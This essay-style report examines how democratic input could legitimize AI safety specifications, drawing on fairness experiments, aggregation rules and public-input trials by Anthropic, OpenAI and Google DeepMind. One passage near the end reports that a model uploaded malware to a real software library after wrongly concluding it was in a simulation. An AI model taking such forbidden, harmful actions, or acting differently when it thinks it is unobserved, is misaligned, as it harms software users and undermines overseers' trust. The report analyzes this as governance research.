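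Some harms should still be impossible. The objection from civil disobedience has little force for these, because nobody needs to order DNA for a deadly virus as a protest, and Rawls's definition excludes violence. But a barrier may also stop harmless acts. Rich thinks this matters little if a block on an illegal drug also stops similar toxic chemicals with no legitimate use, but matters more if a block on pirated software stops lawful sales. The biologist with a harmless DNA order needs a quick way to get the refusal corrected, even if the prohibition has no exceptions.

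A further reply is that limiting a machine does not limit a person. If a grid controller cannot exceed a cap on deaths, residents lose no freedom worth having, and they can still protest, vote and sue. Likewise, a chatbot that refuses to help with tax evasion does not prevent anyone from withholding taxes in protest. This argument is strong wherever people can do the same thing without the machine.

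This reply fails when people can act only through the machine. Suppose a city allows only verified driverless cars on its roads, and their specification forbids them to stop near parliament during an unauthorized demonstration. The rule formally restricts cars, but it also prevents a protester who cannot walk far from attending. The reply also fails if every clinic must order medicines through the same verified system, or if all payments go through software that blocks transfers to a banned organization. It fails too when the machine acts on people who never chose to use it, as Robodebt did. A legislature can keep the reply true by preserving another route, such as manual driving or cash, but the safety guarantee then does not cover the risks of that route.

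### An AI that follows the law

Some of these problems might shrink if machines could interpret rules. Cullen O'Keefe, who leads one of the teams ARIA funded, and three colleagues propose such AI agents in *Law-Following AI* (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that these agents would refuse illegal actions even when those actions served the people they worked for. The proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whatever her employer tells her to do.

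O'Keefe and his colleagues address unclear law by rejecting the assumption that engineers must first translate statutes into code. Language models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them, so an agent might recognize that the gym had become a hospital. But nobody can yet prove that a language model will interpret a law correctly, so this approach gives up the formal guarantee. Every copy of one model may also apply the same mistaken reading to millions of people before a court settles the matter, whereas human officials would read an unclear statute in different ways until then.

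Existing law may also fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many offenses depend on a person's intent, a concept that does not transfer easily to AI, and that actions harmless when people take them can be damaging at an AI system's speed and scale. An agent could then obey every law and still do harm, so legislatures may have to amend the laws as well.

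The proposal only partly addresses unjust law. O'Keefe and his colleagues want AI agents to rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, mainly in high-stakes settings such as government. Such an agent would refuse an official's order to help detain the government's critics illegally. But if the legislature legalized the detentions and the courts upheld them, the agent would comply, whereas some human officials would resign or refuse.

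*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". Such obedience is reassuring only if the law is just. An AI that disobeyed laws it judged unjust would probably be worse, because its developer's training would have shaped that judgment and voters could not remove the AI. It seems better to leave disobedience to people, provided governments keep enough of them in positions where a refusal matters.

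### What each remedy costs

A verified system can make room for human judgment in several ways, each of which weakens or delays the guarantee.

| Remedy | What it adds | Cost to the safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Override by an accountable official | Judgment before the harm happens | The proof does not cover what the official orders |
| Appeal | A hearing after the decision | None at first, but a ruling that changes the specification requires a new proof |
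| Expiry date | A regular occasion to change the rule | The guarantee lapses unless a verified fallback takes over |
| Referral of hard cases to people | Judgment in cases the machine flags | The proof covers only the cases the machine keeps |

Overrides can add a lot of risk. Suppose the verifier shows that the controller has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious accident each year. If an official overrides it ten times a year, and each override has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such an accident, the overrides add a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100 times the controller's limit. But the world model did not include the flooded hospital, so some overrides would reduce the real risk.

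Letting the official choose only among actions that the verifier had already checked would keep most of the guarantee. The official could change the order in which the controller cuts off buildings, for example, but could not overload a power line. That would have been enough to save the patients in the gym. It would not help if every checked action was wrong, so someone would still need the authority to shut the controller down. Officials can also misuse overrides to favor friends, which is a reason to publish each override with the official's name and an explanation.

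Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately preserve human involvement at another. For example, a camera might detect speeding while a person decides whether to issue the fine. This works well for fines, which can wait, but a grid controller may have to act within seconds.

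Appeals weaken the guarantee least and suit losses that money can repair. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, describes an Estonian plan to have an algorithm decide claims of up to €7,000, subject to appeal. At the conference where Shay's team presented its results, the law professor Harry Surden used the example of automated copyright takedowns to argue that appealing should be as easy as enforcement. Robodebt shows that easy appeals are not enough. From 2017 an appeals tribunal rejected some of the debts calculated by averaging, but the department neither challenged those rulings nor stopped averaging, and the rulings were not published. A successful appeal should therefore oblige the operator to review similar cases.

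Expiry dates deal with outdated rules. Mireille Hildebrandt's *Code-driven Law* is subtitled "Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past", and a specification nobody has to revisit could do both. When a specification expires, as when a bargain does, somebody could exploit the threat of returning to the old grid. A verified fallback at reduced capacity would prevent that, but households would face more power cuts while legislators debated.

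Referring hard cases to people seems closest to Aristotle's equity, but it depends on the machine detecting that a case is hard. The controller in the flood classified the gym as a school with no uncertainty. Doctors and residents should therefore be able to flag cases too, and the system needs a safe way to wait for an answer. If a controller makes 1,600 decisions and refers 2% of them, an official has 32 to review, which may be manageable over a week but not over ten minutes. A lower referral rate would save time but miss more cases like the gym.

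Schneier and Penney (2023), in *AI and Microdirectives*, would restrict automated legal enforcement to areas where fundamental rights are not at risk, such as benign administration, and would require oversight even there. But those areas are hard to recognize beforehand. Checking welfare payments against tax records, for example, probably looked like routine administration in 2015. A legislature could treat repeated overrides and successful appeals as a sign that it had misjudged the risk to rights, and suspend the relevant part of the specification until it had considered the cases.

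## Experiments and surveys on whether people accept aggregated rules

Overrides and appeals reveal objections to a rule only after it affects people. Experimenters can look for objections earlier by presenting people with a decision they dislike and varying who made it or how it was made. They measure perceived legitimacy, usually by asking participants how fair the decision was or how willing they are to accept it. Most of these studies concern public policies, city budgets or small sums of money, so they bear on safety specifications only by analogy.

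### Whether winning matters more than a fair process

Tom Tyler, a social psychologist, made the best-known case for fair process in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Their view of the law's legitimacy depended more on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. If the same is true of safety specifications, a fair vote might lead even people on the losing side to accept the result as legitimate.

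But Tyler measured people's own judgments of fairness, and someone who gets what she wants may rate the process as fairer. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) separated the effect of the procedure from that of the outcome, using 27 Swedish experiments, mostly with high school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a decision such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, school classes received about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration. The experimenters varied the procedure, for example by letting participants vote directly or leaving the choice to representatives. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the process had been and how willing they were to accept the result.

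Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. Getting that outcome also made the procedure look fairer in 25 of the 27 experiments. Suppose a direct vote raises perceived fairness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and half of any gain in perceived fairness carries over to acceptance. The vote then raises acceptance by 0.1. If winning also raises perceived fairness by 0.2, and directly adds another 0.1 to acceptance, it raises acceptance by 0.2 in total. In this example, perceived fairness predicts acceptance, as Tyler found, but a government can change only the procedure.

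Direct voting helped more than any other arrangement, while whether experts or elected representatives decided rarely made a difference. Esaiasson and colleagues then asked 1,001 Swedish adults about a current controversy, local bans on begging. This time even a referendum had only a small and not statistically significant effect on acceptance. Two further survey experiments, in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, also found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

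These results weaken the hope that a fair aggregation rule will persuade the losers. But they concern single decisions, and Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over time. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* reports two experiments on authorities from outside the participants' own group, in which fair procedure affected acceptance and intentions to protest only if the authority had a reputation for being unbiased. A grid company that residents already distrust might therefore gain little from consulting them carefully.

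### Who should write the rules for AI

The largest recent study of who should make AI rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

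Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, and proposals written by government roughly three points more often than those written by technology firms. Both figures understate people's preferences, because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs and the same kind of author in about 43%. The figures imply that people picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the aims differed, and the government's proposal about 53% of the time when the authors differed.

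This small preference for government appeared in China, Germany, the UK and the US, but Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favored government more strongly than others did. People who design public procedures often belong to that group, so they may overestimate how much other people care about who writes the rules.

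What a rule would do seems to matter more than where it comes from, as in the Swedish experiments. The survey is weaker evidence about acceptance, because nobody had to live with a proposal they had rejected, and even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. "Government authorities" could mean a parliament or an expert agency, and none of the proposals came from a citizens' assembly or an aggregation formula. No known experiment compares all these origins for AI rules.

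Earlier research on algorithms looked more at supervision than at authorship. Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), had people rate the legitimacy of fictional public decisions. They varied the importance of the decision, the data behind it, the errors it led to and how much humans were involved. Human involvement raised the ratings of algorithmic decisions, especially in parole, policing and healthcare, and even when the system was likely to make significant errors. A grid company could therefore make its controller look more legitimate by appointing an official who can override it but never does. The study predates the wide use of chatbots, so attitudes may have changed.

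General assurances seem to increase acceptance less than visible human involvement does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys and experiments, describes a 2023 Belgian study by Kleizen and colleagues in which information about the ethics of government AI projects had little effect on people's trust in the projects or support for them. People's existing trust in government and worries about privacy predicted their answers better.

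### Rules that people help to write

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let people help build an algorithm that would affect them. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to organizations serving people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each built a model of their own views by choosing between pairs of possible recipients or by writing rules. When a donation came in, each model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings using the Borda count.

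In a test on past donations, the algorithm sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers drive farther. Participants said in interviews that the process made the allocation fairer, and building the models also helped them see inconsistencies in their own past decisions. The study involved a real charity whose decisions affected real people. But only a small group took part, no comparison group received the same algorithm without helping to build it, and a misdirected food donation is easier to forgive than a death. The interviews also provide little evidence about the views of organizations that received less food and had not built a model.

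The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes statements for a group instead of making decisions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts several statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. The members criticize the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

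More than 5,000 people in the UK took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together during the process. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so professional mediators might have done better.

Endorsing a general statement is also much easier than accepting a numerical limit. For a safety specification, the machine would be more useful for learning which reasons residents share before they vote on the number. Someone should still check its predictions against members' real rankings, because the group might otherwise adopt a draft that its members would have ranked lower.

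### Comparing one aggregation rule with another

Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money, lets researchers compare aggregation rules directly. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their combined shares.

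Suppose a town has £60,000 to spend on projects that cost £20,000 each. Its 40 northern voters all vote for the same three northern projects, and its 20 southern voters all vote for one southern project. If the projects with the most votes win, all the money goes to the north. Under equal shares, each voter controls £1,000, so the northerners can afford two projects and the southerners one.

*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 180 students in Zurich voted on 24 fictional projects. The students then saw one result from simple counting and one from equal shares, labeled only A and B. On a five-point scale for fairness, they gave equal shares an average of 3.61 and simple counting 2.99. Students whose favorite projects won under simple counting tended to rate that result as fairer, but there was no significant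 link between winning and perceived fairness under equal shares. Changing the aggregation rule may therefore narrow the gap between winners and losers, which changes of procedure did little to offset in the Swedish experiments.

Yang and colleagues then gave each student one of three explanations and asked them to rate fairness again. The table shows the average ratings before and after the explanation, on a scale from −2 (extremely unfair) to 2 (extremely fair).

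| What the explanation covered | Simple counting | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| How each method works | 0.11, then 0.16 | 0.54, then 1.03 |
| How many of their chosen projects voters got | Negative, then slightly positive | 0.63, then 0.80 |
| How the money was spread across districts and types of project | Near 0, then −0.31 | 0.64, then 0.97 |

Every explanation helped equal shares, but the effect on simple counting depended on which facts the students saw. A city could therefore use accurate figures either to defend simple counting, by publishing those on voters' chosen projects, or to argue for replacing it, by publishing those on districts.

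Students who read how the methods work considered equal shares fairer and more trustworthy than simple counting, even though only 49% said they understood equal shares well, compared with 87% for simple counting. People who accept a rule they don't understand may struggle to notice when someone applies it wrongly.

The students had nothing at stake, but cities have used equal shares with real money. In the Swiss city of Aarau, equal shares funded 17 projects, while simple counting would have funded seven, according to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024). However, *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) recalculated the results of 35 Amsterdam votes and found that equal shares would have given more equal results but lower total satisfaction, as estimated from the ballots.

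Another argument for equal shares, apart from its popularity, is that it gives an official who chooses the ballot format less power over the result than simple counting does. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, had 1,800 people vote in four controlled elections with different ballot formats. The results changed a great deal with the format and the number of voters under simple counting, but stayed much the same under equal shares.

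The method of equal shares works only when there is something to divide. It could help decide which villages get backup generators, but it can't divide a cap on deaths that applies to the whole grid.

### Explaining the result to people who lost

When a decision can't be divided, the losers may get only an explanation. In *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, Alape Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022) tested whether explanations make people more satisfied with the outcome. Each of their 465 American crowd workers took the role of one of 29 voters choosing among three brands of cereal. The experimenters assigned each worker a ranking of the brands and a bonus that depended on which brand won. The bonus for a first choice was four times the bonus for a last choice, but no worker's first choice ever won.

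Some participants received up to three reasons for the result, such as that the winner had beaten each rival head to head. These explanations raised the average rating by 13% to 22% of the gap between it and a perfect score of 5. An average of 3, for example, would rise to about 3.3 or 3.4. The gains were largest among people whose last choice had won, who had lost the most money.

The experimenters also used each of two sets of ballots twice, with a different winner each time. In one version the brand with the most first-place votes won, and in the other the brand that beat each rival head to head won. Explanations raised acceptance in both versions, though only slightly for the brand with the most first-place votes, which people found easier to accept even without an explanation. So a voter can't conclude that the right brand won just because she finds the explanation convincing, since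 she might have found an explanation for the other winner convincing too.

Explanations don't always have an effect. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found that explaining restaurant recommendations for groups did not improve people's understanding of how the system had combined the group's ratings. It also cites an earlier experiment in which explanations changed neither perceived fairness nor satisfaction. Explanations likely mattered less here because choosing a restaurant leaves nobody much worse off. Residents who lose out when a cap on deaths is set would have more reason to read an explanation of it, but also more reason to doubt it.

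Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, asked 181 crowd workers in the US to vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage, and then told each of them that every decision had gone against their vote. About half first used a display that let them explore other people's views and hear recordings of the experiences behind them. The display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 76th percentile. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34 standard deviations, a less certain result (p = 0.06). It had no measurable effect on support for the policies themselves.

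People came to trust a decision they still thought was wrong, which is what defenders of aggregation could hope for. But the experimenters had fixed the results in advance. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a selection of people who mostly opposed it, and opponents saw one that mostly supported it. Some participants who never saw the display correctly suspected that someone had rigged the process, yet the display made people trust the process more.

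This method was a sensible way to ensure that everyone lost, but a company could also use it to sell a specification. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, mention a distinction between full openness about how a decision was made and giving the public reasons for it. Fulay and colleagues' participants heard many reasons but could not see how the experimenters had selected those reasons. Residents would need both, with an independent check that the company had not left out inconvenient opinions.

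Taking part can also make losing harder to accept. About half of the participants had done a 45-minute interview with an AI, and they felt more heard than the others. Yet the display raised their trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.71 for people without an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that more consultation always increases acceptance.

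### An experiment on a safety specification

No known study asks people to accept or reject a formal safety specification. An experiment about the power grid could start by asking residents how many hours of power cuts they would accept to prevent a death. It would then obtain five proposed limits, one each from an expert panel, the grid company, a legislative committee, a citizens' assembly and a formula that aggregates the residents' answers.

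The experimenters would need to separate people's opinion of the method from their opinion of the limit. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) divides a decision into the inputs, the rule applied to them and the outcome. If the assembly and the formula both arrived at six deaths a year, experimenters could truthfully tell some residents that the limit came from the assembly and others that it came from the formula. Since the limit would be identical, any difference in acceptance would be due to its origin. The experimenters could adjust the options until all five proposals agreed on at least one question.

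The analysis should focus on residents who wanted a different limit. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two origins takes about 400 people in each group, so five origins would require about 2,000 such residents. If half the participants wanted a different limit, the experiment would need about 4,000 people, fewer than a third of the number Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

Participants would also have to understand what they were judging. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) points out that a valid comparison of two aggregation rules requires confirming that people know what each rule would produce from any set of votes. Residents could show this by working out the result from a few sample ballots before rating anything. The experimenters could then ask whether the system should be introduced, as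 *Better Together?* (2024) asked lay people before and after an explanation.

One group should receive a bad specification, such as one that always cuts off the same village, with an explanation as polished as those the other groups receive. If the explanation raised acceptance of the bad specification as much as it did for a reasonable one, officials could learn little from high ratings about whether they had chosen well. Experimenters would have to debrief participants afterwards and should not let anyone put the bad specification into use.

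For ethical reasons, a first trial with real stakes should involve something less dangerous than a grid. A university could use the five methods to set a speed limit for delivery robots on its campus, where a lower limit slows deliveries but reduces collisions with pedestrians. Researchers could collect ratings and also count complaints and appeals over several months. They should question people again after a robot has bumped into them or made a late delivery, because people who accept a limit on paper may change their minds once it has harmed or inconvenienced them.

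## Trials of public input into AI rules

Since 2023, AI companies have asked members of the public how chatbots should behave, and one company trained a model on the answers. These trials are simpler than the campus experiment. The rules are in ordinary language, and nobody proves that a model obeys them. But the trials show how much control the companies gave up when they consulted the public.

### Anthropic's public constitution

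Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic introduced the method in 2022 and itself wrote the constitution for its chatbot, Claude. In 2023 the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write one (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

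The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

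Participants contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks. The moderators also removed "The AI should report illegal activity", because a constitution cannot give a chatbot the means to report anything. That reason is technically sound, but the removal kept a view about what AI should do out of the result.

### How group-aware consensus works

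The researchers then had to choose among the remaining statements. Polis places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides the map into opinion groups. In this trial it found two groups, one almost twice as large as the other. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member agrees with a statement. The product of these probabilities is the statement's group-aware consensus.

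Suppose 900 people are in group A and 100 in group B.

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should refuse to discuss weapons | 98% | 30% | 91.2% | 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29 |
| The AI should admit when it is unsure | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

The cutoff in the trial was 0.723, so the statement about weapons fails even though more people agree with it. As with the Nash product, one low score pulls down the total, and the 100 people in group B together have as much influence as the 900 in group A.

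*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Anthropic's process still involves a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. But the formula for passing a statement requires more than a simple majority. If two groups support a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree for it to pass.

But the score protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. Suppose wheelchair users make up 5% of each of two groups and all reject a statement that everyone else supports. The score is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, so the statement easily passes. The result also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 86% support in every group passes if there are two groups, but scores 0.64 and fails if there are three. Participants did not vote on how they were divided into groups.

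The researchers chose how many public statements to include for practical reasons, not moral ones. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, which made the two constitutions comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They published their data and code, so critics can try other choices.

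Finally, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias in all nine social categories tested and did about as well as the other model in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that public input does not have to make a model worse.

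The trial by Huang and colleagues is weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked, because they had no direct way to measure that. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow particular principles. The public constitution also had no rule for which principle should prevail when two conflict, so the model had to settle those cases. In a safety specification, the public would mainly need to decide such trade-offs.

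In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude's constitution, but it kept drafting the document itself. It consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, for the 84-page version published in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

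### OpenAI's public-input programs

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic input. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews several of the projects. One used Polis to let participants set priorities for AI policy. Another had a language model write statements that it predicted people would support more than their own. According to Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT*, a third asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot on divisive subjects such as abortion, and compiled the answers into a "moral graph" for training. The grants paid for methods and did not oblige OpenAI to adopt any result. In early 2024 the company formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its products, according to OODA Loop.

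The team's work concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and that August OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a fuller trial. In that trial, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. They did not read the Model Spec. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI looked for differences between its rankings and the participants'.

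People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained this model on human preference data, which may have raised the agreement. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers had also chosen the prompts, and language models had written the answers. OpenAI asked for answers from different points of view, but these may still have left out what some people wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 language models.

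A researcher and a language model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, which then went through OpenAI's internal review. OpenAI adopted some for the next version, postponed others, and set some aside as undesirable or impractical. It mainly distinguished clarifications of wording from changes of principle. It said it was less likely to change the rules with the highest authority, which users cannot override. Reviewers considered risks that participants could not see from individual prompts, such as a more permissive rule helping someone manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

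In January 2026 OpenAI released the participants' reasons as well. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. One way of scoring answers multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion written by a participant had only that participant's rating, so a ready-made criterion with the same average rating from 16 people counted twice as much. Adding a criterion therefore gave a participant less influence over the score than the researchers had.

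OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback is one of several sources of changes, and no outside group has a vote.

### Language models that speak for citizens

OpenAI's trials used language models to interpret what people wanted. This lets researchers consult many more people, but the models can leave out disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted relevant Islamic context and another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. A language model helped reduce the list of criteria to four compatible ones, which included neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

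Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers often discard cases on which people disagree, which teaches models a consensus that doesn't exist. Defenders can reply that officials who read thousands of comments also miss things. OpenAI published the full list beside the summary, so anyone can check what the summary left out.

One of the grant projects went beyond summarizing people's views and used a language model to predict them. In that project, 84% of participants said the statement the model assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". This is a useful check on the predictions, but participants who recognize their opinion in a statement have not thereby authorized a model to vote for them.

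Google DeepMind tested a way for people to keep more control, described in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). Each person had an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion with other agents. In the main human experiment, 746 people tried this and two alternatives for dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one alternative, people joined the discussion themselves. In the other, a single AI model interviewed them and decided alone.

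Most people preferred to take part themselves. They liked the agents better than the single model, and the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation. But even when people took part directly, the other participants were AI agents, so the study did not compare the agents with a discussion among people.

In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, if they spoke later, or if they were based on Claude Opus 5. Telling an agent to rely more on logical argument had no significant effect. If people chose their own agents, those who wrote shrewder instructions or could afford a more persuasive model might get more than an equal say. The organizers could give everyone the same model and a word limit, but citizens would then depend on the organizers to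 set fair terms.

Lazar and Manuali argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions, because taking part has value in itself and people who disagree deeply need fair and transparent procedures. They are more hopeful about using the models to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. An agent that asks a resident which power cuts she could tolerate, then shows her a draft answer to correct, would fit both views better than one that votes for her without consulting her.

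### Who could refuse the result

The developers kept the main decisions in every trial.

| Trial | Who set the agenda | How the inputs were combined | Who could refuse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Researchers wrote the first statements, participants added others | Group-aware consensus, then merging by hand | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | The funded teams, within OpenAI's theme | Polls, discussions and language models | OpenAI |
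| OpenAI, 2025 | Researchers chose the prompts | Researchers and a language model proposed rules | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Researchers chose the budget priorities | Agents negotiated and another model wrote the budget | No product depended on it |

None of these trials let participants revoke the result. OpenAI invited its participants back for a second study, and 685 returned, but they ranked new answers and did not vote on the changed rules.

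Governments have also consulted the public about AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. Meta's work with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has grown into a consortium of companies that asks people around the world how to design AI. These efforts pass opinions to the people who make the rules. Rose reports that public trust in Taiwan rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, alongside new digital consultations. A different party was in power by 2020, so the consultations may explain only part of the rise.

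### Proposals that would add authority

In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that constitutions written by AI companies leave two gaps in legitimacy. People cannot follow how a complex model reaches its decisions, and a company's universal principles do not come from any particular political community. He proposes that citizens help draft a constitution that developers must use to train every frontier model in the jurisdiction. "AI courts" would apply the constitution's principles to concrete cases, and their rulings would guide later training.

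This would remove the developer's power to ignore the result, and the courts could handle cases the drafters had not foreseen. But even if citizens had full authority over the text, models might not follow it. The Harvard Gazette describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a real software library because it had wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, arguably breaking one of the constitution's strictest rules.

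Frazier (2026) proposes a milder form of pressure in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. It would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organizations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore all three, but it could not then sell models to the federal government under contracts that required one of them. The next Council could keep, amend or replace the constitutions.

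The Council would therefore make a real decision and could reverse it at regular intervals. But voters could not dismiss its members, and an equal chance of being selected would not give people an equal say. The Council would better meet the standard of democratic authorization if Congress created it by statute and could overrule it. It would also choose only among finished texts, and each company could pick the least demanding of the three.

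*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) concerns national AI models and uses Denmark as its running example. It proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the majority's and minority's wording, with the reasons for each, and the deliberating body would reconsider it at every scheduled review. A chatbot could explain both positions to a user, but a system controlling a power grid must either cut off a village or keep it connected. In that case, the minority text could only inform the next revision or serve as a reason to refer the decision to a person.

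### Objections and replies

Critics may doubt that ordinary people are competent to write AI rules. Participants in OpenAI's trial ranked the answers to each prompt without weighing principles against each other, such as adults' access to erotica against children's safety. Frazier's plan partly addresses this doubt, because Council members would have months to learn, and a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each constitution behave.

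The trials don't settle the question, since they mostly asked for general principles. In Anthropic's trial, the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points or more on at least half of the statements. Google DeepMind's simulated citizens agreed so quickly on general policies that the researchers switched to having them divide a fixed budget, where more for one priority meant less for another. A cap on deaths that leaves people without electricity for hours involves a tradeoff much closer to the budget task.

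Self-selection is harder to avoid. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Anthropic's screening excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI, who may still be affected by it. Random selection helps, but people with demanding jobs or small children are more likely to decline two years of service. Good pay and a right to return to one's job would reduce this problem. Small groups could still be left out by chance. In a purely random draw of 100 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population would have no members about 37% of the time.

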